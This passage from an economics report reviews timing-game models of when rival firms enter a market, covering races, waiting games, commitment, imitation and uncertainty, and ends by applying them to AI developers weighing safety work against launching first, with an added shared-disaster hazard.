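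Lambertini and Tedeschi's explanation is that a patient firm waits for a better product while an impatient one takes the early profit, but the formulas in their paper do not support the lower range. At k = 0.01, the cost is $1.6 million a year in the broad market. If the leader enters with the quality they calculate, the follower earns about $5 million from a weaker product and $18 million from a better one, so it would overtake the leader.

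The error seems to come from the choice of product to test. The test uses an overtaking product about 5.5 times as good as the leader's, which would take 60 years to develop and so would lose money. The most profitable overtaking product is about 1.8 times as good as the leader's and takes 19 years to develop.

The leader's own comparison is also reversed. Its profits from the two plans are indeed equal at a k of about 0.0203, but below that value the formulas give it a higher profit from entering weak. Just above that value, entering strong is more profitable, provided the follower then accepts the lower position. At k = 0.03 the follower wouldn't, because it earns about $14 million by overtaking and $2 million by staying below. So at both of these values the weak product comes first and the strong one second.

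| Yearly development cost | k | First entry | Second entry | Leader's lifetime profit | Follower's lifetime profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 0 | 11.4 years | 31.4 years | $129 million | $20 million |
| $1.6 million | 0.01 | 11.0 years | 30.3 years | $118 million | $17 million |
| $4.8 million | 0.03 | 10.2 years | 28.1 years | $95 million | $11 million |

These figures come from applying the paper's formulas to the broad market, with the follower free to overtake. The leader earns six to nine times as much as the follower. This supports Lambertini and Tedeschi's main point, that an early firm with an inferior product can do very well, and extends it to cases where development is cheap.

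In each row the leader's quality is about 57% of the follower's. This is close to four sevenths, the ratio at which a firm with a weaker product earns most against a better rival. If the products are closer in quality, the two firms compete too hard on price, and if they are further apart, the weaker one is worth too little to buyers. The leader's quality therefore suits the years after the follower enters, but the follower enters so late that almost all of the leader's profit comes before then.

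### Why the models disagree

Lambertini and Tedeschi attribute the contrast with Dutta and colleagues, in whose model the follower earns more, to the shape of the cost function. That explanation is hard to accept because, in the first row of the table above, the leader earns far more even when development costs nothing.

The next table keeps the broad market and a constant development cost of $4.8 million a year. It changes only when the follower starts and whether the firms know in advance who will lead, one at a time.

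| Follower starts work | Who leads | First entry | Second entry | Leader's lifetime profit | Follower's lifetime profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the first launch | Fixed in advance | 10.2 years | 28.1 years | $95 million | $11 million |
| On the same day as the leader | Fixed in advance | 7.6 years | 15.3 years | $61 million | $49 million |
| On the same day as the leader | Open to either firm | 6.3 years | 14.0 years | $60 million | $60 million |

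Starting work on the same day as the leader is worth $38 million to the follower and costs the leader $34 million. If the follower instead starts from nothing when the leader launches, it has to repeat all the leader's work before it can begin to pull ahead, and the leader sells alone for 18 years instead of eight. Leaving open which firm leads matters less. The threat of preemption brings both entries forward by a little over a year, which gives the follower another $11 million and costs the leader about $1 million.

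This is the most useful result in the comparison for a careful developer. A company that works alongside its rivals but releases later so it can improve its product is the follower in the last two rows. A company that starts only after a rival has shown what can be sold is in the first row, where a better product does not make up for the late start.

The shape of the cost function affects where a second-mover advantage begins. If the cost stays the same from year to year and both firms start together, the race becomes a waiting game at about $9 million a year. At that cost, each firm expects to earn only around a third of what it would if development were free. With Hoppe's rising cost, the switch comes at $1 million per unit of quality reached, or $6 million a year for a firm six years into development. A waiting game can therefore arise even if costs don't rise with quality, as long as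 they take a large share of the profit.

In Dutta and colleagues' model, the follower could earn more with free development only because every buyer had to buy something. Hoppe-Wewetzer and Lehmann-Grube let buyers refuse, as do Lambertini and Tedeschi, so forced purchase doesn't explain why these two pairs of economists disagree with each other.

In Lambertini and Tedeschi's model, buyers' tastes for quality always span one unit, from b − 1 to b, and the formulas apply only if some buyers refuse both products. The weaker product is priced at about b/8 per unit of quality, so some buyers refuse it only if b − 1 is less than b/8, or b is below about 1.14. Willingness to pay for quality can therefore hardly vary within the model, even though they conclude that a low willingness to pay favours a weak first entry. Differences in k have to come from the discount rate and the cost of development.

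Pennings's *Optimal pricing and quality choice when investment in quality is irreversible* describes a similar advantage for a weak leader, in a model where quality costs money but takes no time. The roles of leader and follower are again fixed. The number of buyers varies randomly, and the follower can wait to invest until the market is large enough to justify it. When demand is fairly predictable, the leader chooses the higher quality and the follower enters at once with a cheaper product, so the leader earns 1.03 and the follower 0.16 in Pennings's units.

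When uncertainty is higher, the leader does better with a weak product, because a follower planning an expensive one will wait. In the first such case Pennings calculates, the follower waits until the market is 3.7 times its original size, and the leader earns 3.04 to the follower's 0.43. At the highest level of uncertainty, the follower waits until the market is ten times its original size and earns 2.25 to the leader's 3.19. Greater uncertainty therefore helps the follower a good deal, but the follower still earns less than the leader in all of these cases.

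All the models with development time assume that a unit of quality takes a year, however much a firm spends. In *Time-to-market in vertically differentiated industries*, Bacchiega, Gabszewicz and Tarola (2007) let firms pay to shorten the delay between an innovation and its launch, and a shorter delay costs more. A firm then weighs the monopoly profits from an early launch against the savings from a slower one. They find that the weaker product arrives first in some cases and the better one in others. If firms can pay to develop faster, a better product need not be late, and a developer with enough funding may be able to do extra work on quality without giving its rival a long head start.

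## Unequal firms, commitment and more than two entrants

In a waiting game, each firm would rather enter second, but one of them has to go first. In the broad market, when development costs $2 million a year per unit of quality reached, the follower earns $55.5 million and the leader $41.6 million. Smirnov and Wait assume "for convenience" that one firm has a slightly weaker bargaining position and accepts the leader's lower profit.

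Without an assumption like this, the firms may fall into the standoff described earlier, in which neither can expect more than the leader's profit. *Symmetric Equilibria in Stochastic Timing Games* (2015) proves a general form of this limit for firms whose prospects stay equal throughout the game. To do better, the firms need something that settles their roles in advance, such as a difference between them or a commitment by one.

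### An incumbent with profits to protect

Dutta and colleagues consider a firm that already sells an older product. It earns π a year until either firm launches the new technology, which makes the old product worthless. If the first launch is at date x, the old product adds π(1 − e^(−ρx))/ρ to the incumbent's lifetime profit whether the incumbent leads or follows, so the crossing date doesn't change. But the incumbent would prefer to lead later than it would without the old product, because launching ends its existing income.

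Dutta and colleagues find that the newcomer will lead, with the incumbent following, only if π is above a critical level.

Suppose the incumbent earns $3 million a year in the market just described. The newcomer's best date for leading is year 4.1, and the incumbent's is year 4.7. The newcomer earns $41.6 million by leading at its best date, but about $47 million by following an incumbent that enters at year 4.7. The incumbent also prefers to follow, since it earns about $66 million, counting its old product, if the newcomer leads and $52 million if it leads. Either firm can be the leader in a subgame perfect equilibrium.

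Dutta and colleagues choose between the two equilibria by forward induction, which means inferring a player's intentions from what it has already given up. Suppose both firms expect the newcomer to lead, but year 4.1 passes without a launch. The newcomer has passed up $41.6 million, and leading at any later date would pay it less, so its delay makes sense only if it intends to follow. The incumbent should conclude this and launch at year 4.7. Knowing that, the newcomer has good reason to let its date pass. The incumbent can't use delay in the same way, because its own best date comes later and it has given nothing up by year 4.1.

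As π rises, the incumbent's best date to lead moves later, and following becomes less attractive to the newcomer. When π is about $4.7 million a year, the incumbent would lead at year 5.1, and following would be worth only $41.6 million to the newcomer. Above that level of π, the newcomer prefers to lead, so the incumbent can wait. For comparison, the leader earns about $16 million a year from the new product while it is alone in the market.

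The critical level is much lower in Dutta and colleagues' own example, where development is free and every buyer must buy something. In the broad market it is about $0.35 million a year, roughly 1% of what the new product first earns, and that share never exceeds 3% however diverse buyers' tastes are. They write in their abstract that incumbents "may well be the early innovators", but in their example this applies only to incumbents with almost no profit to protect.

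The inference itself is also open to doubt. Subgame perfection allows the incumbent to treat a missed date as a mistake and keep expecting the newcomer to launch at any moment. The criterion that Dutta and colleagues borrow from the game theorist Eric van Damme rules this out, however little profit the newcomer gives up by waiting. But the leader's profit curve is nearly flat around its peak, so waiting three months past year 4.1 costs the newcomer only about $0.1 million. An incumbent could easily blame such a delay on a technical problem. It would also need to know the newcomer's costs and progress to tell that a date had been missed. I expect forward induction to work badly for new technologies, where launches are delayed for many reasons.

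Dutta and colleagues' result for another kind of incumbent is more robust. This incumbent has no product in the market but sells similar ones, so it would earn more from a monopoly than the newcomer would. If that advantage is larger than any it has once both products are on sale, the incumbent reaches its crossing date sooner. For a period, the incumbent would then rather lead and the newcomer would rather follow. The incumbent is certain to enter during that period if neither firm already has, so the newcomer can safely wait. By backward induction, the incumbent leads at its preferred date. Any such difference between the firms, however small, is enough to determine which enters first.

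*Electoral competition with endogenous leadership* (Schmidt, Karp and Streekstra, 2025) reaches a similar result for two candidates choosing when to announce their platforms. Each would gain by seeing the other's platform before announcing their own, but in the only equilibrium the stronger candidate announces first.

### Entering early although following pays more

The newcomer would rather follow a rival that enters at year 4.1 than lead at that date, but it would rather lead then than follow a rival that enters after year 5.1. A firm can therefore be the leader even though following pays more on the day it enters.

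In *Blocking entry in a timing game with asymmetric players*, Smirnov and Wait (2018) build this comparison into a general method for unequal firms. They also let the leader's curve have several peaks, as it would if a firm could launch with current technology or wait for something better. Suppose firm A wants to wait for the better technology, but firm B would enter before A was ready. If A earns more by leading with the current technology than by following B, it launches the current technology first. Smirnov and Wait call this blocking entry, and it can lead to the wrong firm entering first, at the wrong time and with the wrong technology.

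In that model, each firm's profit from following can only fall as the first entry happens later. Smirnov and Wait (2021), in *Preemption with a second-mover advantage*, drop this restriction and find that a firm may preempt its rival even when both would rather follow than lead at every date.

In a hypothetical example, two firms renew their technology in alternate years, A in years 1 and 3 and B in years 2 and 4. A firm that enters first with old technology loses money, while its rival does very well as the follower. If neither firm has entered by the end of year 4, the opportunity disappears. Lifetime profits, in millions of dollars, are as follows.

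| Year of first entry | A leads: A's profit | A leads: B's profit | B leads: B's profit | B leads: A's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 22 | −5 | 45 |
| 2 | −5 | 55 | 30 | 15 |
| 3 | 40 | 25 | −5 | 65 |
| 4 | −5 | 75 | 50 | 35 |

A's two curves are in the second and last columns, and B's are in the two between them. In every year, each firm would earn more by following than by leading. In year 1, for example, A would earn 45 by following B and 20 by leading.

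But B will never lead in year 1, so A can't get the 45. If the firms reach year 4, B leads and A gets 35. A would do better to lead in year 3, which would earn it 40 and leave B with 25. B would therefore lead in year 2, which would earn it 30 and leave A with 15. So A leads in year 1 and earns 20, while B earns 22. If B had let A wait until year 3, A would have earned 40 and B 25.

The working paper that preceded the article, *Preemption with a Second-Mover Advantage* (2020), compares this to the centipede game, in which two players take turns choosing whether to end the game or let the total payoff grow. If both players reason backward from the last turn, the first player ends the game immediately. This prediction depends on each firm trusting the other to reason through every remaining step, and it becomes less convincing as the number of steps grows.

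The example also works only if the profit from following rises and falls over time. If B's profit from following never rose, B would lose nothing when A entered early. The early launch harms both firms because A's product in year 3 would open a bigger market for both.

Either firm could prevent the early launch with a binding promise. If B could rule out entering in year 2, A would wait until year 3 and B would earn 25 instead of 22. If A could promise never to lead, B would wait until year 4 and A would earn 35 instead of 20. Neither promise is believable on its own, because B would want to break its promise in year 2 and A in year 3.

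Unequal firms also complicate public policy. When firms are identical, a higher reward for leading brings the first entry forward or leaves it unchanged. Smirnov and Wait (2018) argue that it can also delay the first entry when firms are unequal, because the reward may change which firm leads.

### Customers who stay with the first product

Switching costs are one reason a follower's profit might rise when the leader enters later. In Smirnov and Wait's switching-cost model, quality is the square of development time, and a customer whom the leader has served for τ years will switch only for extra value of at least τ²/2. The follower therefore has to offer more extra value the longer the leader has been alone in the market.

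Suppose the leader enters in year 4. If the follower enters in year 6, switching costs reduce its yearly profit by 15% and raise the leader's by 21%. If the follower enters in year 8, with a much better product, they reduce its yearly profit by 27% and raise the leader's by 36%. The follower still earns several times as much per year as the leader, but switching costs make each year of waiting less valuable.

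Their earlier example, in which customers become attached to the first seller, is easier to solve. The market brings in $100 million a year at a fixed price. Production costs start equal to the price and fall by 10% a year, but a firm keeps the technology it enters with. The discount rate is 10%. When the second firm enters τ years after the first, the first keeps a share of 1 − 0.5e^(−0.05τ), which is half the market if τ is zero and 70% if τ is ten. If the market lasts indefinitely, the follower enters at year 5.1 if the leader entered before then, and otherwise enters at the same time as the leader.

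| First entry | Leader's lifetime profit | Follower's lifetime profit |
|---|---|---|
| Year 0 | $0 | $93 million |
| Year 2.0 (crossing date) | $103 million | $103 million |
| Year 3.9 (preferred date) | $127 million | $113 million |
| Year 5.1 | $120 million | $120 million |
| Year 6.9 | $125 million | $125 million |

In most of the earlier models, delaying the first entry reduced the follower's profit or left it unchanged. Here, delaying it until almost year seven raises the follower's profit, because the leader has had less time to win over customers. Both firms would earn $125 million by entering together at year 6.9. But either could earn slightly more by entering alone at year 3.9, and that threat sets off a race to enter first. The race moves the first entry up to year 2.0, and each firm earns $103 million, nearly a fifth less than if they had entered together.

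Attached customers reduce what a careful developer can earn from a better product, and they make its rival more likely to rush.

### Three or more firms

With only two firms, the one that waits is sure of second place. A third firm removes that certainty.

In the earlier example where entry gets cheaper over time, two firms entered at years 10.1 and 13.0 and earned 577 each. If there is a third identical firm, and yearly profit falls from 300 each to 180 each once all three have entered, the last firm enters at year 15.1. The other two enter together at year 11.4, and all three each earn 280.

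The third firm brings the second entry forward by 19 months, because two firms now compete to enter second. But it delays the first entry by 15 months, because the first entrant would no longer have the market to itself for long enough to justify the higher cost of entering early. The launches therefore cluster, even though no firm has copied or learned from another.

When two unequal firms play a preemption game, the more efficient one enters first. Argenziano and Schmidt-Dengler (2012), in *Inefficient Entry Order in Preemption Games*, give a counterexample with three firms in which this order is reversed. Matros, Smirnov and Wait (2023), in *Sunk costs, entry and clustering*, find that three firms always enter in order of entry cost, lowest first, if those costs differ enough, but that the order can change if the costs are closer together.

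In *General timing games with multiple players*, Matros, Smirnov and Wait (2026) extend the analysis to any number of unequal firms whose leader curves may have several peaks. They identify conditions under which the familiar outcomes, a race or a second-mover advantage, still occur, and they offer a new explanation for clusters among unequal firms. They also find cases in which no equilibrium exists unless firms randomize.

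The 2018 model shows how that can happen with two firms. Suppose B plans to enter at its best date, and A would rather lead on that date than follow. A then plans to enter just before B. B is content to follow, so it drops its plan. But A then does better by waiting, since its profit from leading is still rising. If A waits, B again wants to enter at its best date, and the cycle repeats. A developer can't use a model of this kind to predict when its rival will enter.

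### Committing to a date

Sun (2025), in *To Commit or Not to Commit in Product-Innovation Timing Games*, asks what a firm gains by fixing its entry date in advance. In the model, quality improves with time, development costs more as the product gets better, and buyers may refuse both products. Sun compares games where both firms, only one, or neither can commit, and finds that the firms enter at different dates in all three.

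Development is very expensive in Sun's worked example, so both firms launch early. In the broad market with a 10% discount rate, the cost corresponds to $16 million a year per unit of quality reached. Sun proves that if only one firm can commit, it will choose to enter second, and both firms will enter sooner than if both could commit. The size of this effect can be found by solving the model's equations.

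| Who commits | First entry | Second entry | Leader's lifetime profit | Follower's lifetime profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither firm | 7.1 months | 25.6 months | $4.5 million | $25.8 million |
| Both firms | 6.8 months | 25.5 months | $4.5 million | $26.4 million |
| Only the follower | 6.4 months | 22.8 months | $4.1 million | $26.8 million |

When only one firm commits to an entry date, it chooses a date slightly earlier than it otherwise would. This shortens the leader's time alone in the market, so the leader launches sooner with a weaker product, and the follower faces less competition afterwards. Securing the follower's role is worth more than $20 million to the committed firm, because once it is bound to enter late, its rival's best response is to lead. Choosing the date well adds at most $1 million in the table.

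If both firms can commit, either could name the later date, so it is again unclear which one follows. Sun therefore lets the firms choose whether to commit. If each must first publicly announce whether it will commit, both commit. If a firm can commit only by naming a date, without knowing whether its rival has done the same, Sun finds it more plausible that one firm commits and the other waits and responds.

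### What an announcement to wait is worth

Sun's example is a waiting game, where a firm that commits to entering late gets the better role. The wording of the announcement matters more when the firms would otherwise race, as in the broad market with free development and buyers who may refuse. Suppose firm A makes an announcement and its rival believes it.

| A's announcement | First entry | A's entry | Rival's lifetime profit | A's lifetime profit |
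|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.1 years | 15.7 years | $90.9 million | $90.9 million |
| "We will let our rival go first" | 9.6 years | 18.2 years | $94.4 million | $74.0 million |
| "We will enter at year 15.7" | 6.4 years | 15.7 years | $91.5 million | $95.7 million |

The first row covers the case where A turns out to be the follower, although both firms earn the same in the race. The open-ended promise costs A $17 million. It removes the threat that made the rival hurry, so the rival improves its product for another two and a half years. A also has to wait longer, because its product must be better than the rival's.

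Naming a fixed date has the opposite effect. The rival can no longer push A's entry back by delaying its own, so each month it waits shortens its time alone in the market by a month. The rival therefore enters earlier than it would have in the race, with a weaker product, and both firms earn more than they would have without the announcement.

A's promises are not always credible. In the waiting game at the start of this section, even an open-ended promise is credible, because A earns $55.5 million by keeping it and at most $41.6 million by breaking it, as long as the rival does not delay too long. In the race, A would earn about $94 million instead of $74 million by breaking the same promise and entering just before year 9.6. A sensible rival would expect this and race anyway, which spares A the loss. The promise to stay out until a fixed date is also hard to make credible, because A would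 have to wait until year 15.7 even if the rival had not launched by year 8, when A would rather lead than follow.

A third developer weakens all of these promises, because it can take the second place that A was counting on. An AI company that promises to hold a model back until it passes certain safety tests has not committed to a date. A rival that expects the tests to take a long time has little reason to hurry, while one that expects them to end soon may launch early to get some time alone in the market.

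## Learning from the first entrant under uncertainty

In most of the models so far, both firms know what the market is worth, and the follower gains only extra time to develop its product. When nobody knows whether a product will sell, a firm can also gain by waiting to see whether its rival's product sells. It may then be able to copy that product for less than the rival spent developing it.

Suppose entry costs $30 million. If the product succeeds, the leader earns $70 million in revenue over the life of the market and the follower earns $50 million. If it fails, neither earns anything. The leader has to pay the entry cost before it knows whether the product will succeed, while the follower sees the result first and stays out of a failed market. Ignoring the time the follower spends waiting, a 50% chance of success gives the leader an expected profit of $5 million and the follower $10 million.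 At 70%, the leader's expected profit is $19 million and the follower's is $14 million.

Information alone therefore makes following more profitable only if failure is likely enough, which in this example means a chance of success below 60%. If success is certain, the follower has nothing to learn and makes $20 million to the leader's $40 million. To earn more than the leader, the follower would then need to enter for less than $10 million or have a product good enough to bring in more than $20 million extra.

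*Innovation and imitation incentives in dynamic duopoly* (Billette de Villemeur, Ruble and Versaevel, 2014) describes an earlier model by Hoppe in which the follower invests only if the leader's technology proves profitable. A low chance of success therefore leads to a waiting game.

A careful AI developer could learn from a rival's launch what sells and which failures to guard against, unless the rival's failure is an accident that ends both firms' profits.

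### Pioneers, early followers and late entrants

A follower may not see how well the leader is doing. Chen, Ishida and Mukherjee (2022), in *Pioneer, Early Follower or Late Entrant*, assume that the follower sees only that the leader has entered, because a new market's long-run profit usually takes time to become clear.

Suppose two firms are researching a market that is either good or bad. If it is bad, each firm that has not yet entered has some chance every year of discovering this, and it keeps the discovery to itself. A good market produces no bad news, so a firm grows more confident with each year that passes without any. When one firm enters, its rival learns that the entrant had received no bad news.

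Chen and colleagues plot a case in which the market has a 30% chance of being good. Entry might cost $30 million, and a good market might earn a firm $10 million a year if it is alone, or $5 million a year if it has one competitor. Firms earn nothing in a bad market. The discount rate is 10%, and a firm researching a bad market learns that it is bad at a rate of 10% a year.

A firm that expects to share the market should enter once it is 75% sure that the market is good. Researching alone, it needs 19.5 years without bad news to become that confident. A rival's entry shortens the wait, because the firm can now count the rival's research as well as its own. If the leader enters in year 4, the follower has the equivalent of eight years of research and waits another 11.5 years. If the leader enters in year 10, the follower has the equivalent of 20 years and enters immediately.

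Early entry therefore reveals little and leaves the leader alone in the market for a long time. The model's solution for this case has the following pattern.

| Years since research began | What firms without bad news do | What the other firm does after an entry |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1.9 | Neither enters | – |
| 1.9 to 5.6 | Each may enter at a random time | Waits 8 to 16 years, then enters if it still has no bad news |
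| 5.6 to 20.9 | Neither enters | – |
| After 20.9 | Each may enter at a random time | Enters immediately if it has no bad news |

Chen and colleagues call a firm that enters in the early period a pioneer and its rival, if it follows, a late entrant. In the last period, they call the second firm an early follower because it enters right after the first.

In the early period, the firms race to enter first. Their entry times are random because a firm that knew its rival's date would enter just before it. By year 5.6, an entry would reveal too much and give the leader too little time alone, but neither firm is yet confident enough to enter a market it will have to share, so both wait. In the last period, each firm would rather go second, because the leader's rival will follow at once unless it has learned that the market is bad.

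The race uses up almost all of the pioneer's advantage. A firm sure of going first would enter in year 4.6 and expect $1.49 million, valued at the start. In the race, each firm expects only $0.45 million, compared with $0.43 million if pioneering were impossible. Chen and colleagues prove that some gain always remains, because the pioneer's entry informs its rival.

A pioneer is more likely when competition between two firms is fierce, because having the market to itself is then worth more to a firm. If two competing firms each earned $6 million a year instead of $5 million, there would be no pioneer, and neither firm would enter before year 15.4.

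The early race also depends on the leader's results staying hidden. Chen and colleagues note that preemption would have no benefit if the leader could tell almost immediately whether the market was good and left if it was bad. Each firm would then wait for the other to enter. A developer whose sales become public soon after launch comes close to this case.

### When following costs less

Copying can give the follower an advantage even if both firms know exactly what the market is worth. *Strategic Investment under Uncertainty with First- and Second-mover Advantages* (Dai, Jiang and Wang, 2023) models a market whose total profit varies randomly but is visible to both firms. The leader collects all of this profit until the follower enters, and then each firm collects half. The firms are identical, but whichever enters second pays less to enter.

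In their main numerical case, market profit grows by 2% a year on average, with a volatility of 10%, and the discount rate is 4%. If the follower pays $50 million to enter and the leader pays 28% more, or $64 million, the firms' behaviour before anyone has entered falls into five regions.

| Yearly profit in the whole market | Before the first entry | After the first entry |
|---|---|---|
| Below $2.7 million | Both wait for the market to grow | – |
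| $2.7 to $3.6 million | Both try to enter, and chance decides who leads | The follower waits until the market reaches about $4.9 million |
| $3.6 to $4.1 million | Each would rather follow, but may enter at a random time | The follower waits until the market reaches about $4.9 million |
| $4.1 to $6.4 million | Both wait, each hoping to follow | – |
| Above $6.4 million | Each would rather follow, but may enter at a random time | The follower enters immediately |

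Surprisingly, a larger market does not always bring earlier entry. In the fourth region, the firms wait, even though they would have raced to enter a smaller market. A leader would have to share the market immediately or soon after entering, and half of the profit is not yet enough to justify paying $64 million.

In practice, the last three of the five regions matter only if the market is already large when the firms first get the chance to enter. Market profit in the model changes randomly but never jumps, so a market that starts small must pass through $2.7 million as it grows, and the firms race to enter as soon as it reaches that level.

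The racing region disappears if leading costs at least 30% more than following. If the leader pays $80 million and the follower still pays $50 million, neither firm enters until the market earns $7.8 million a year. Above that level, each may enter at a random time.

Each firm's chance of entering has to make its rival indifferent between entering and waiting. In a market earning $8 million a year, a leader would have to share the market immediately, so it would collect $4 million a year and pay $3.2 million in interest on its entry cost. Waiting costs a firm the difference, $0.8 million a year, but saves it $30 million if the rival enters in the meantime. The expected saving equals the cost when the rival enters at a rate of 2.7% a year, so a firm is willing to wait even when its rival is unlikely to enter soon.

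### Between the race and the standoff

Billette de Villemeur and colleagues study almost the same situation but ask how the outcome changes as imitation gets more expensive. They find a critical imitation cost at which the firms neither race to enter first nor wait for each other to do so. Each firm enters when it would if the roles of leader and follower were fixed in advance, and both make the same profit.

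Their formula applies directly to the case above, with the leader's cost held at $80 million. The last column gives the firms' joint profit, valued while the market is still small, as a share of what they could make by cooperating.

| Follower's entry cost | Outcome | Yearly market profit at first entry | Joint profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million | Waiting game | $7.8 million or more, at random | 61% |
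| $55 million | Waiting game | $3.9 million or more, at random | 64% |
| $61.4 million | Neither | $3.9 million | 74% |
| $70 million | Race | $2.8 million | 68% |
| $80 million | Race | $2.5 million | 61% |

The firms' joint profit is highest when the follower's entry cost is at the critical level, about 77% of what the leader pays. Even then, joint profit is 26% lower than under cooperation, because the second entry costs money and adds nothing to the market's total profit. A race between firms with equal costs wastes exactly as much as a waiting game in which the follower pays $50 million to enter.

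The table also shows that cheaper imitation alone does not put the follower ahead. At $70 million, the follower saves an eighth of the leader's cost, and the firms still race to lead. The saving has to outweigh the profit the leader earns while it is alone in the market, and that profit depends on how hard the firms compete once both have entered. If sharing the market left each firm with a third of the monopoly profit instead of half, the follower's critical cost would fall from 77% to 58% of the leader's.

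Imitation costs can differ a lot within one industry. Billette de Villemeur and colleagues contrast vaccines with ordinary medicines, which are easy to copy without patent protection. The hardest parts of making a vaccine are often production processes that a rival cannot work out from the finished product, and the rival must also pay for its own clinical trials. A company that makes both might therefore face a waiting game in ordinary medicines and a race in vaccines.

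Governments can use patents to raise the cost of imitation. In a later article, *Dynamic competition and intellectual property rights in a model of product development*, the same economists find that waiting games arise when demand grows fast and is volatile, and that patents should then keep imitation from becoming too cheap. When growth and volatility are low, patents should make imitation expensive enough to start a race, if firms would otherwise imitate more than is good for society.

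### Choosing quality and date together

In the last three models, the follower's product is no better than the leader's. In *Strategic Quality Choice under Uncertainty*, Pawlina and Kort let each firm choose when to enter and how much to spend on quality, while the number of buyers changes randomly. Improving quality costs money but takes no time, and the roles of leader and follower are fixed.

The follower generally chooses the higher quality, even though its technology is no better, because it enters when there are more buyers and each improvement earns more. With a volatility of 15% and moderately similar products, the follower enters a market 2.6 times as large as the leader did, and its quality is 43% higher. The leader's lifetime profit is still 48% higher than the follower's because it spends years as the only seller.

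If the products are very similar and the firms compete on price, the follower can make its product good enough to drive the leader out of the market. The leader can only delay the follower, by raising the quality of its own product so that the follower has to spend more and wait for a larger market.

This defence is expensive. At the same volatility, the leader chooses 2.6 times the quality it would without a rival, and waits for a market almost ten times as large before entering. The follower still drives it out later, and the leader's lifetime profit is 79% lower than the follower's. If the roles were not fixed, neither firm would want to lead on these terms.

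Pawlina and Kort also let the leader change its quality once, when the follower enters. With this option, in the case with moderately similar products, the leader goes from earning 48% more than the follower to earning 88% less. The follower knows that the leader is no longer committed to its original quality, and chooses a product that makes leaving the market the leader's best option. In the model of Dutta and colleagues, by contrast, a second launch protected the early firm.

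There are two reasons to doubt this result. In the model, the leader gets back everything it spent on quality if it leaves, which makes it much easier to drive out. A software developer could not recover its research spending and would have reason to keep selling an old product while it made any profit. The 88% figure is also suspect because the follower's reported entry point is a smaller market size than the leader's, even though the model allows the follower to enter only second.

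### What waiting for a rival costs

A follower can learn from a leader, or copy it, only if somebody leads. In the case from Chen and colleagues, there is a 39% chance that a good market will have no pioneer. It then stays empty for at least 20.9 years, and on average for almost five years longer than that, although both firms would have profited from entering much sooner. A bad market can stay empty forever, but the firms always enter a good one eventually because neither ever receives bad news about it.

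Chen and colleagues compare the two firms' entry dates with those that would maximize their joint profit. By that standard, both firms in the model enter too early when the second arrives long after the first, and usually too late when it arrives soon after.

Customer loyalty to the first seller reduced both firms' profits in an earlier model, but it can raise their joint profit here. Chen and colleagues argue that this loyalty encourages a pioneer to enter and share what it knows.

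Delays can be long even when everyone can see that the market is profitable. In the case from Dai and colleagues where leading costs $80 million and following costs $50 million, a market earning $8 million a year has only a 4% chance of attracting an entrant within one year and a 19% chance within four. Even a market earning $100 million a year, more than the cost of leading, would have a 4.5% chance of still being empty a year later. If growth is slow and volatility is high, a market could also shrink permanently while both firms wait.

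If the firms could decide in advance which would lead, the leader would enter as soon as the market reached $7.8 million, and the loss of joint profit would fall from 39% to about 30%. Most of the loss would remain because the leader would still expect its rival to follow immediately, so it would wait for a market twice as large as a firm with no rival would need.

A waiting game can also turn into a race before anyone has moved. In *Quick or Persistent?*, two firms share a market where neither makes a profit. Either can pay to move to a new market, leaving its rival alone in the old one. While the old market is more attractive, each firm waits for the other to leave. If the new market improves enough, both rush to move. The risk of such a race gives a firm a reason to move earlier, when it would still rather be the one that stays.

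## Theory applied to AI developers who race or wait

The follower in the entry models spends its extra time making a product that buyers like better. A careful AI developer spends at least part of that time on safety. The models apply to it only if safety earns money in the way that quality does, which takes four conditions:

- The market is still open when the careful developer arrives. Its rival hasn't locked in the customers or used its lead to shut out competition.
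- Buyers pay for safety. They will pay for a model that makes fewer costly mistakes in their own work, but have little reason to pay for one that is less likely to help a stranger build a weapon.
- The early product does not catch up after launch. A rushed developer that can patch its model while selling it gives up little by releasing early.
- The early firm's accident does not ruin the follower.

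Sales records are needed to tell whether today's market meets these conditions, but the example with evenly spread tastes shows how much depends on them. The small second-mover advantage in that example would disappear if buyers placed no value on 4% of what the follower's extra years added to its product. If a developer used a large part of its delay to protect outsiders, the share that buyers didn't value would be well over 4%, and the developer would lose the advantage.

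The fourth condition has no counterpart in ordinary markets, where a rival's accident is usually good for business.

### Adding a shared disaster to the entry model

Dutta and colleagues' model contains no accidents. The calculation below adds them to the example and is original to this report. Suppose there is no danger before the first product goes on sale. After that, there is a constant chance h per year of a disaster that ends both firms' profits, even if the second firm is still developing its product.

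After the first entry, both firms therefore discount future profit at ρ + h instead of ρ. The follower's best delay falls from 1/ρ to 1/(ρ + h), and the two profit curves become

F(x) = e^(−ρx) · e^(−1) · r(θ*)/(ρ + h)

L(x) = e^(−ρx) · [(1 − e^(−1)) · R(x) + e^(−1) · r(−θ*)]/(ρ + h), with θ* = 1/(ρ + h).

Solving for the crossing date and the leader's preferred date as before gives

x' = 0.776 · (1 − (a/b)²)/(ρ + h)

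xM = 1/ρ − 0.259 · (1 − 2a/b)²/(ρ + h).

Both reduce to the original formulas when h is zero. Maturation requires xM to come no later than x'. Even in the most favourable case, where a/b is close to zero, this condition fails once h exceeds about 3.5% of ρ. At a discount rate of 10%, that is a hazard of 0.35% a year, or one disaster in about 290 years.

The next table uses this most favourable case, with a discount rate of 10%.

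| Yearly hazard, h | Crossing date, x' | Preferred date, xM | First entry | Second entry | Chance of disaster before the second entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.8 years | 7.4 years | 7.4 years | 17.4 years | 0% |
| 0.5% | 7.4 years | 7.5 years | 7.4 years | 16.9 years | 5% |
| 2% | 6.5 years | 7.8 years | 6.5 years | 14.8 years | 15% |
| 10% | 3.9 years | 8.7 years | 3.9 years | 8.9 years | 39% |

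In the last row, where the hazard equals the discount rate, the first entry comes at 0.388/ρ, although a leader safe from preemption would wait until 0.871/ρ. As a check, if the keenest buyer pays $4 per unit of quality and there are a million buyers per dollar of taste, both curves give a lifetime profit of $44.4 million at year 3.9.

The firms rush because the danger hurts the follower more than the leader. The leader earns money from the day it launches, while the follower earns nothing until its delay is over, and in the last row there is a 39% chance that no market will be left by then. The follower therefore waits only five years instead of ten, which halves its lead in quality and so its yearly profit. Following becomes so unattractive that each firm would rather lead from year 3.9 onwards.

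Neither firm wants this. Nothing can go wrong until someone launches, so a leader with no rival to fear would wait longer than it would in a market without that risk. But waiting protects a firm only while its rival also waits.

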